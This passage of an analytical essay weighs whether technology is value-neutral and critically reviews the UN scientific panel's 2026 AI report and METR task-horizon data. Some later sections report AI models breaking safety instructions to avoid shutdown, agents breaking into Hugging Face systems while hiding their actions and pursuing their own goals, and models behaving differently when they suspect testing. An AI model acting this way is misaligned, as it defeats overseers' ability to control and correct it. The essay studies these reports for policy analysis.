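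The strongest claim is that an artefact itself embodies values. On this view, both the bench and the people who ordered it are hostile to the homeless. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this claim.

Sybren Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) treats the neutrality thesis as the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody moral values. One possible counterexample would refute that claim, so a critic of neutrality can accept that many technologies are neutral. Formica's statement that technology is never neutral, taken literally, rules out even one neutral technology, so refuting the neutrality thesis is not enough to establish it.

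Formica's view was also close to that of the EU's delegate. The EU's statement that technology is not good or bad in itself would contradict him only if it meant that use alone matters. The delegate wanted safeguards in design, so is unlikely to have meant that. A system's design can favour some outcomes without making the system good or bad in every setting. Boaz Miller rejects neutrality in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), but he accepts that any values in an artefact depend on a context. For example, he writes that a gun drifting in outer space is neutral.

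There may still be exceptions to the EU's formula. Miller follows the philosopher Eric Katz in treating the furnaces and gas chambers of the Nazi death camps as evil in themselves, because their makers designed them in detail for mass murder. Few AI systems are remotely like that. On ordinary systems, the two delegations seem to have held compatible views but emphasized different parts of them.

### The dispute over embodied values

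The modern debate owes much to *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), in which the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical things can embody forms of power and authority. His most famous example is about two hundred low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches.

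Historians have disputed this account of Moses's motives since at least 1999, and Miller adopts it only for the sake of argument. Heyndels thinks the dispute makes little difference to the philosophy, since an imaginary bridge built for that purpose would be just as good a counterexample. The case is interesting because nobody has to misuse the bridge, and even a bus driver with no prejudice has to turn round.

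Winner also described technologies that are political in another way, because they require, or fit very well with, particular political relationships. This description may fit AI better than the example of the bridges does. *Antiqua et Nova* raises the concern that a few powerful companies control the main applications of AI. If building the best models takes more money than all but a few firms can raise, the technology may favour concentrated power even when no designer wants that, though this could change if costs fell.

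The American philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the fullest defence of neutrality in 2014. As Miller reconstructs it, Pitt's main argument is that artefacts contain values in an interesting sense only if we can identify those values empirically, and we can't. Pitt concludes that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially. He asks where the value is in a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses. The drawing gives a height, but it also gives the depth of the roadbed, and nobody calls that a value. He also asks whether the finished bridge's values have a colour or a weight.

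Pitt also argues that the same object can mean different things to different people, as a university football stadium means prestige to the president and a career to the players. Effects can also go against intentions. If bus makers had responded to Moses by selling lower buses, his bridges would not have kept anyone from the beach. And if "technology has values" means only that people weigh costs against safety when they build things, he adds, it is true of all human decisions, not just those about technology.

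Miller answers that values can be present without being easy to see, and may be more effective when hidden. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function, and has those features for no other good reason. The bars on the bench pass this test. Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that built things last. American attitudes to race changed a great deal after Moses, but the bridges remained and, if Winner was right, kept in effect a decision that the public would no longer accept.

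This reply works better for concrete than for software, because a company can retrain a model or withdraw it within months. But Miller's examples include old computer systems that organisations are afraid to replace because nobody fully understands them any more. An AI model that a hospital or a tax office has built its procedures around could become equally hard to remove.

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with most of the reasoning. He points out that a value can be hard to notice without being impossible to identify. He thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artefact as a mere physical object. You can't tell that a hammer is bad from its weight and measurements alone. You need to know what it is for, and historians and social scientists routinely find out what things are for. Once we can identify the function of a bench or a sea dike, we can ask whether that function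 serves or violates some moral value.

He extends this to functions that nobody intended. Miller mentions a Hewlett-Packard camera that, in a 2009 video, followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The makers presumably did not intend to exclude anyone. Heyndels argues that such a product can still go against fairness because it contributes to an existing inequality, and that its makers may be to blame for not checking.

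Pitt could reply that all of these values come from people, and Heyndels more or less agrees, since he traces them to human intentions or culpable inattention. The disagreement over whether the value is "in" the object therefore seems partly about words. Miller insists that it has practical consequences, because engineers who believe in neutrality tend to leave moral questions to the users. He may be right about the engineers, but believing in neutrality doesn't require them to do this, since someone who accepts Pitt's whole argument can still hold a designer responsible for harm the designer should have foreseen.

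None of the objections refutes the mild claim about designers' choices, and Pitt objects only that it is trivial. The claim that systems favour some outcomes also holds wherever there is evidence that they do. The claim that technologies embody values is plausible for things with a clear purpose, such as the bench, but much less settled for a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of different things. Formica's practical conclusion, that ethics must shape the technical work from the outset, needs only the first two claims, so it would hold even if Pitt were right about where values are located.

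### An algorithm that measured cost

An example from American health care shows what Formica meant by a system's choices about what it "measures, ignores, and optimises". *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. The program gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital studied, patients scoring in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration.

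The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input, and the hospitals treated that figure as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Sicker people generally do cost more, but American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones, partly because Black patients had poorer access to treatment. On average, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The program therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

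At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be selected. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

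In Formica's terms, the program measured spending, ignored unequal access to care and optimised the prediction of cost, and by that standard it worked well. The harm did not depend on malicious use, so a rule against misuse would not have caught it. The repair came from changing the design, which supports his point about starting early, but it also shows that a later correction can achieve a great deal.

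The case gives less support to the claim that artefacts embody values. The program would probably fail Miller's test, because there were ordinary reasons to predict cost. Insurers care about it, and the data are easy to get. Heyndels's account of unintended functions fits better. The program also reflected an assumption that cost tracks need. Saying that it reflected its designers' *priorities* would be misleading if that suggests they wanted this result, but Formica's sentence mentions assumptions as well as priorities.

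### Values in what language models write

Unlike the health-care program, which produced a single number, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces advice, arguments and refusals. This makes its leanings easier to read but much harder to summarise. In *Values in the Wild*, Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for these leanings in people's conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. From one week of anonymised use in February 2025, they kept about 308,000 conversations that called for some judgement and not just facts, and used another AI model to identify the values that Claude's answers expressed.

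The researchers found that Claude expressed 3,307 distinct values. The most common were those of a good assistant, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others depended on the subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in questions about disputed events. Claude strongly supported the values users expressed in 28% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%, mostly when users wanted something unethical.

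The study is good evidence that a chatbot's answers are not neutral. Some of the lean is clearly deliberate, since Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. The study is weaker evidence about the exact mix of values. One of Anthropic's own models classified the values, and it might have detected most easily those it had learned to express. The models studied are also well out of date, and a system does not necessarily hold the values that appear in its text.

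In an essay published by the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, John Danaher suggests that the idea that technology is neutral has seemed so attractive because there has always been a human to praise or blame for what a technology does. He thinks the idea would clearly fail if a technology developed preferences of its own and acted on them.

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican instead maintains that only human beings are moral agents and that AI systems ultimately pursue goals people have given them, so its case against neutrality depends entirely on those people. Yet the Vatican concedes that human control may weaken as systems become better at learning for themselves. If a model picked up a tendency in training that nobody had chosen or noticed, the model would not be neutral, but the tendency could hardly be called its developers' worldview.

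### What depends on faith, and where critics may object

The arguments about bridges, benches and risk scores don't need a religious premise. Winner, Miller and Heyndels argue without one, and anyone can repeat the comparison of patients. The Vatican introduces the subject by asking how AI fits into God's plan, but its observation that products reflect the people behind them would be true even if there were no such plan.

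Faith matters more to the question of what a *good* vision of the human person would be. The note grounds dignity in the belief that God created people in his image, and concludes that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements. Many secular people accept that conclusion for other reasons, and the note offers human rights as common ground. But people who agree on the word "dignity" can still disagree about who has it. The note counts an unborn child among those whose dignity is intact. A government that rejected this would judge an AI system for selecting embryos quite differently, even if it agreed with the Holy See that such a system is not neutral.

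The Pope's warning against a morality "determined by a few" is open to the obvious objection that the Church's leaders are also few. He would presumably answer that he is asking for wider participation and does not propose to write the rules himself. That is a fair answer about procedure, but it leaves open what he would say if communities took part, asked their questions and then chose a vision of the person that he thinks is wrong.

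Scheffer, who praises the encyclical warmly and finds its views on war well grounded in international law, raises the most concrete objection. He notes that Ukraine has used AI in autonomous weapons to defend itself against Russia, and thinks few would deny such weapons to a nation fighting for survival. The Pope accepts self-defence "in the strictest sense" but distrusts autonomous weapons, arguing that their mere existence makes it easier to resort to force.

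Both may be right, because one defender can be justified in using a weapon that makes war more likely once every army has it. The Pope is also arguing that the weapon is not neutral, since he says it favours war whoever holds it. Testing that claim would require evidence of how states with such weapons have behaved, and the drone's design drawings would add little.

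## What the panel's July 2026 report found and how strong its evidence is

The Panel is not allowed to study weapons like these, but on civilian AI its *Preliminary Report* is the closest thing governments have to the assessment Formica asked for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released it on 1 July and, in the press release, called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

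The report has 58 pages and 386 references and is written for policymakers in every region. After an executive summary, the Panel explains why governments need an assessment now, presents eight cross-cutting findings, and covers seven domains, one for each working group. A short final part lists gaps in the evidence. In its disclaimer about "broad consensus", the Panel also describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

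The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the summary on its web page in the UN's six official languages, but the full text only in English and French. Many officials will therefore know the report only through its summary, which is less precise than the full text in several places.

### The main findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is most positive about task-specific AI, meaning systems built for one well-defined job. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The Panel partly credits an existing care network, which made sure patients got follow-up treatment. It also says AI helps schools, farms and companies most when trained staff, good data and working institutions are already in place.

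An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye illustrates how much a chatbot's design can matter. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. When the researchers tested them later, users of the ordinary chatbot did worse than students without AI. The tutoring version reduced this harm. A ministry choosing between such products would therefore need later test results as well as practice scores.

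The Panel describes harms including sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), child sexual abuse material made with AI, chatbots that encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts, and criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks. It also thinks AI can erode people's shared sense of what is real. It is especially worried about agents. It writes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate their instructions.

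Few countries have much influence over AI development. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and everyone else shares the remaining 10%. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of these models. The Panel worries that such concentration lets a few firms charge high prices and concentrates political power. It specifies in the body of the report, but not in the summary, that the supercomputer shares cover the 500 largest *known* clusters. Secret clusters are not in the data, so the exact shares are less certain than they look, though it would take a lot of hidden capacity to change the order.

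Unequal access, as the Panel uses the term, includes poor internet connections, dependence on foreign models and language barriers. A quarter of the world's people are still offline. Even a well-connected country may depend on foreign models that it can't inspect, test or adapt. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but models work well in only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

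On children's rights, the Panel accepts that AI can help with information, education and expression, but devotes far more space to discussing abuse images, manipulative companions and talking toys. It opposes banning minors from all generative AI because a ban would block useful educational and medical applications and leave adults unprotected. This position is sensible enough, but it is hard to read as anything but policy advice.

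The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, for which independent testing is standard.

### Evidence for the benefits

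The sources behind these findings vary a good deal, so readers have to trace some of the findings to their sources to judge how far to trust them.

The Panel's leading scientific example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. According to the summary, AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, over three million researchers use them, and the work has accelerated drug design, vaccine development and research on antibiotic resistance. These figures measure output and uptake, but not how accurate the predictions are or how much sooner any drug reached a patient. Showing that AlphaFold accelerated research would require comparing similar projects with and without it.

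AlphaFold is surely useful, since millions of scientists use it. But the report's claim about it appears only in the summary and has no reference. That is strange for a flagship example, and a little awkward because one member of the Panel works for Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold.

The evidence on breast cancer is much stronger. In its summary, the Panel says only that radiologists have used AI to detect the disease earlier, but in the body of the report it cites MASAI, a Swedish trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three published analyses. The investigators randomly assigned women in the public screening programme to have their scans read with AI support or by two readers, the standard procedure. Among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

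"Earlier" is a fair description, because AI-supported reading found more cancers at screening without an increase in cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of these "interval cancers" was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI, and was equally good at clearing women who had none.

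We don't know whether women live longer as a result, because the investigators did not set out to measure deaths. They also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Specialists interpret this gap differently. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and argues that this suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may well be right, but some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to matter, so longer follow-up would be more convincing.

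The Panel's evidence is weaker on where such results apply. It cites MASAI in a sentence on the gains from task-specific AI that ends "in resource-limited settings", but the trial took place in Sweden, one of the richest countries in the world. Sánchez searched two Latin American databases as well as the usual ones and found no eligible study from that region. Elsewhere the Panel itself warns that the evidence comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places, but it seems not to have applied that warning here.

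The Panel makes a more troubling claim in the same chapter, that an AI health assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% accuracy in deciding how urgently patients needed care, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. It names neither the assistant nor the country, but it cites a trade-magazine article about a SberHealth assistant built on GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank. Andrei Neznamov, the Panel member to whom Ukraine objected, is a managing director at Sberbank.

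There is no evidence that Neznamov wrote or promoted this sentence. The figures may be correct, but a company's test result in a trade magazine is weak evidence for a claim about diagnosis, and readers can't take the company's interest into account without knowing which company it is. An outside reviewer would probably have asked for a better source, or at least the company's name.

### Evidence for the harms

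The Panel relies heavily on individual cases for its evidence of harm from chatbots. The summary links sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, to "several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths". The fullest example comes from a mother's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Her 14-year-old son had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot character and told it about his severe distress before he took his own life. According to the Panel, the chatbot stayed in character and did not suggest professional help.

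If the account is accurate, it is good evidence that a safeguard failed, whatever else contributed to the boy's death. It doesn't show how often such failures happen, or whether he would have lived without the chatbot. The Panel estimates that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. Among that many users, some will be in crisis at any given moment, and some will die soon after a conversation that played no part in their death. Distinguishing these deaths from ones a chatbot contributed to would require comparing similar people who do and do not use chatbots. That is difficult, and the most direct experiment would be unethical.

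The Panel is mostly careful about this. It writes "linked to", which is weaker than "caused", and notes in the body that the claims in the court cases are allegations. It also cites an experimental paper in *Science* in which Cheng and colleagues concluded that sycophantic AI promotes dependence. That makes the proposed mechanism more believable, though dependence is very different from suicide. The Panel is less careful when it writes that studies document harmful responses in 9% of interactions. The sentence has no reference of its own, so readers can't tell whether the 9% refers to ordinary conversations or to prompts that researchers wrote to provoke a bad answer, which would mean very different things.

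The figures on sexual deepfakes of children have other limits. The Panel cites a UNICEF brief's estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. This estimate was almost certainly scaled up from a survey of some children, but the Panel gives neither the sample nor the margin of error. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, whose analysts assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. That count is a solid minimum, but it depends on how hard the analysts looked and on what people reported to them.

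The Panel then writes that such material is "increasing exponentially", but the report gives a count for only one year, which can't establish any rate of growth. A count of 8,000 items is serious whether or not the growth is exponential. The Panel also writes in one chapter that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women, but in another it claims only that the vast majority of targets in deepfake *pornography* are women. The narrower claim is easier to believe, because the Panel's own pages on elections discuss fakes of politicians, many of whom are men.

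The report's evidence on elections is also less settled than its general findings suggest. In those findings, the Panel refers to documented cases of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections, with no mention of disagreement among experts. In a later box, it describes the annulment of Romania's presidential election, where the dispute was partly about whether a platform had shown one candidate's content more often. There it acknowledges that experts disagree about AI's role in such cases.

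### Jobs and growth

The Panel acknowledges that the economic evidence is mixed. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

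The Panel's explanation may be true, but these two studies support it only weakly. The American figure covers young people in exposed jobs, while the Panel doesn't give an age group for the Danish result. If AI mainly affects people at the start of their careers, an average that includes older workers could hide the effect in either country. The American decline is also relative, so it could partly reflect something else that affected the same occupations at the same time, such as a fall in hiring by technology firms. A fair test of the Panel's explanation would compare the same age group and occupations in both countries.

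Forecasts of growth differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (roughly, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.71% over ten years. Goldman Sachs projected a 7% rise in global output over a decade. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages collapse. The Panel describes the forecasts as spanning "an order of magnitude". The range is far wider if the full-automation scenario is included, though the forecasts do not all measure the same thing.

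The Panel then uses a large survey of economists and other forecasters to anchor the range. In the main text, it gives the median forecast as AI contributing about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030. In a footnote, it describes the same 1.2% as productivity growth, without attributing it to AI. If the footnote is right, the figure includes growth from every cause, and AI's share could be small. A finance ministry could easily rely on the wrong interpretation in its budget.

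The summary has other slips of this kind. It says automated laboratories have made materials discovery ten times faster, but the body of the report describes a tenfold increase in data throughput. A laboratory can collect data ten times faster without making discoveries ten times faster. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, without naming a country. The body gives a figure of roughly 60% for the United States, compared with 1940.

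At least one of the errors is an understatement. The Panel reports a 1,000% increase in the number of security bugs fixed each month in the Firefox web browser after its developers began using advanced AI models, but the figures it gives, from 20 or 30 a month to 423, amount to an increase of at least 1,300%. The errors look more like the result of haste than of bias. The members had about three months from their first meeting to publication, and a patient outsider with the reference list could have caught most of these mistakes in a week.

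### The evidence dilemma

The Panel's most important idea is the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need good evidence to govern AI well, but by the time they have it, the harm may already have happened, and the Panel notes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible". If they act before they have that evidence, they may burden a useful technology to prevent a harm that never comes.

Which way a government should err in this dilemma depends on how much harm each mistake would do and how easily it could be undone. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, places a fairly small burden on them, and a government can drop the rule if the reports turn out to be trivial. Forbidding a whole line of research is harder to justify on thin evidence. The Panel doesn't work through such cases, perhaps because doing so would bring it close to recommending policy. It calls the dilemma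 "serious but not insurmountable" and hopes that watching how systems behave after release will help.

Some models recognise when they are being tested before release, and the Panel writes that leading systems are getting better at it. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. A model can also suspect a test without changing its behaviour. A bad result still counts, and is arguably more worrying if the model suspected it was being watched. More broadly, the British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

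The Panel takes the idea of the dilemma from the *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. It draws on that report at least six more times, including for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The earlier report came out in February, with a secretariat in the British government's AI institute. The Panel covers a wider subject that includes farming, schools, culture, jobs and languages, so its more original contribution is the material on unequal access and on countries that use AI without building it.

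The Panel is candid about what it doesn't know. It lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up across whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how far it helps terrorists or criminals to make biological and chemical weapons
- its environmental cost
- the full effects of its supply chain
- which governance instruments work
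- what it does to individuals and societies over time

This list of gaps is useful, and in places it undercuts the earlier chapters. In its chapter on democracy, the Panel writes that AI-made falsehoods and fake consensus "corrode the shared reality" that democratic debate requires. Yet it lists as a gap that the path from individuals' use of AI to effects on society "remains poorly understood". These statements can both be true if corrosion is a danger that researchers have only begun to measure, but then the chapter should have said "may corrode". Similarly, the Panel is confident that AI's demand for energy and water is growing, but it reports that there is no standard way to measure a system's environmental impact over its whole life.

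### The thematic briefs and what events have overtaken

In July the Panel wrote that AI systems had violated safety instructions "in laboratory settings" to avoid being shut down. It added that cases of agents violating instructions were accumulating, but the laboratory behavior was its clearest example. That evidence was out of date within weeks, because during the summer AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

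The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. Its press release of 21 September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Bengio said that all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

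The Panel draws the lesson that somebody neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Both can be true, since better security might have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. A single incident can establish that such behavior is possible, which the laboratory results could not do, but not how common it is. The Panel stresses that this was not an isolated observation, and the AI Security Institute also reports an incident in its own testing.

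The Panel rightly neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as reassuring. One case is not enough to support its statement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". By calling the brief an "advance unedited version", the Panel is at least open about how quickly it had to work.

The Panel's later brief on building AI capacity is calmer than the July report. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a 20 November entry in the UN Innovation Network's library, summarises its findings. Countries need not develop frontier models to benefit from AI, and task-specific systems in health and agriculture have already brought documented gains. In some languages with little training data, however, users can get round a model's safety protections more easily. The Panel points to tests that countries develop with native speakers, which let a government check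 how a system performs for its own population. This is closer to what the developing countries had asked for in June than most of the July report was.

The Panel had named neither subject in its July list of briefs, though it had left itself free to add others. Its decision to put the Hugging Face incident first is understandable, but governments may now wait longer for the planned brief on which rules work.

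The report's measurements of what AI can do have also aged. Its benchmark scores end in spring 2026, and some of its comparisons were already old by then. In one of these, agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but did worse than them on eight-hour tasks. The Panel described those results as a lower bound. The findings on screening, languages and unequal access should stay accurate for longer, because hospitals and schools change more slowly than AI models.

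### Praise and criticism

The warmest praise came from the UN. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News (2026), and he told governments not to wait. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, went further in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release and called the report's findings on inequality "independently verified". That description is wrong, or at best very loose, because the members gathered and weighed other people's research and reported no outside review of the result. Neither man is a disinterested judge, since Guterres had proposed the members and Gill's office supported them.

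Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, emphasised that the report's authors came from all five of the UN's regional groups and from a range of fields. This breadth is a strength, and it probably explains why the report has a page on mistranslated Tigrinya. But the reference list shows that a diverse panel still needs to check its work.

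The sharpest criticism concerned responsibility. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) starts from the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had defined AI by its pursuit of "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the Panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio thinks policies based on such wording will overlook the developers. He also argues that warnings about AI's terrifying power give the industry free advertising.

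Salvaggio is right about the definition, and Formica could have made the same complaint, but it is less clear that the omission does much damage. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel also writes that the main drivers of harm are "design and deployment decisions". It adds that persuasion by AI is "engineered, not inevitable", and that systems optimised for engagement and scale "are not neutral". These are some of the plainest statements in the report, and all of them attribute the effects of AI to people's choices. As for advertising, a warning can help a company's sales and still be true. Whether AI agents can escape control depends on the evidence about agents, and OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted the publicity from the Hugging Face incident.

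Salvaggio also observes that the Panel's examples of harm come mainly from language models and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI. This is broadly correct, though the Turkish tutor was a chatbot and much of the surveillance that worries the Panel uses facial recognition. The Panel is open about the distinction and may simply be reporting what researchers have found. But it makes the benefits and harms harder for governments to compare, because the systems with the best-documented benefits are not the ones that a billion people use every week.

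### Opportunities and risks

Formica had asked for an assessment of opportunities as well as risks, and India had asked the Panel to give them equal attention, but the report devotes more space to risks. Only one of its eight general findings is mainly about benefits, and it covers the conditions needed for AI to be useful. Most of the others concern concentration, inequality, loss of control or damage to rights and public debate.

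The co-chairs' statements at the launch went further in the same direction. Ressa said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The news agency IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) opened with AI outpacing governments' capacity to regulate it. The explainer on the UN Regional Information Centre's website gave a milder message, that the Panel considers AI "neither inherently good nor bad".

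Equal length is a poor test of balance, however. A doctor reviewing a drug doesn't need to give its benefits and side effects the same number of pages. The Panel's own definition of balance, judging the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", is better, but the Panel didn't always apply the same standard to benefits and harms. To support a sentence about AI that exploits people's cognitive and emotional weaknesses, it cites two studies in which conversations with AI *reduced* belief in conspiracy theories. The studies are relevant, since the same power to persuade could do harm, but a balanced account would have mentioned the reduction, which most governments would welcome.

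However, the Panel also accepted two claims that favour AI, about AlphaFold and the Russian health assistant, on very little evidence, so it was careless with claims on both sides. The strongest evidence examined here, the Swedish trial, is also about a benefit, while much of the evidence of harm consists of cases and counts. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because researchers can randomly assign women to a new way of reading scans but can't randomly assign teenagers to a dangerous chatbot. India would have reason to find the report tilted towards risk, but less reason to think the Panel had ignored good evidence of benefits. The Panel cites a fair amount of that evidence, though it too often describes it badly.

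## Whether AI is outrunning the rules, and whether assessing it slows progress

Formica told the General Assembly that the gap between AI and the rules for it is widening. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a similar finding, that capabilities are advancing faster than "the ability to measure or govern them". But nearly all its evidence concerns measurement, such as tests that models have memorised or that have become too easy for them, and it gives no figure for how fast the rules are growing.

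Baerbock made a weaker claim than Formica. According to UN Transcripts, she said a recurring lesson of innovation is that technology often moves faster than people's ability to govern it. Her claim would be true even if the gap between technology and the rules never grew.

### What would count as widening

Laws and AI capability have no common unit, but one way to compare them is to measure how far the rules lag behind in time. Suppose the rules always suit the AI of L months ago, and some measure of capability doubles every d months. Today's AI then scores 2^(L/d) times as high on that measure as the AI the rules were made for.

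If the rules lag 18 months behind AI, and the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every six months, the newest systems can always handle tasks eight times as long as those handled by the systems the rules suit. When the rules suit systems that can handle one-hour tasks, the newest systems can handle eight-hour tasks, a difference of seven hours. Eighteen months later, the rules suit systems that can handle eight-hour tasks and the newest can handle 64-hour tasks, a difference of 56 hours. The gap therefore widens when measured in hours, even though the lag and the ratio stay the same.

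The ratio grows only if the technology speeds up or the rules lag it by a longer time. This stricter reading of Formica's claim can be tested, at least roughly.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

The best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

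An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes its work in much less than two hours. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

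In its summary, the Panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. About 21 months passed between the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to create the Panel, and the *Preliminary Report*. That is enough time for three doublings at the slower rate and 5.25 at the faster one, so the tasks became between 8 and 38 times as long.

The range is wide because the answer depends on which models one includes. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and published separate doubling times for different starting years. Applied to the same 21 months, the various rates give these results:

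| Source of the rate | Doubling time | Doublings in 21 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's summary, slow end | 7 months | 3 | 8 times |
| Panel's summary, fast end | 4 months | 5.25 | 38 times |
| Panel's chart, since October 2024 | 4.6 months | 4.6 | 24 times |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.3 | 10 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 4.9 | 30 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 7.2 | 150 times |

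The rate since October 2024 is probably the best single choice, because it covers almost exactly the period in question. It is also faster than the 6.6 months the Panel's chart gives for earlier years. If the rules lag by 18 months, that change in speed alone raises the ratio from about 7 to about 15. To keep it at 7, governments would have had to cut the lag to about 12.5 months.

These figures are uncertain. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with these tasks. Even so, horizons are clearly getting longer. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach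 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

### Why task length is not capability in general

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with the project and other people's judgement. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. An entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a standard automated test.

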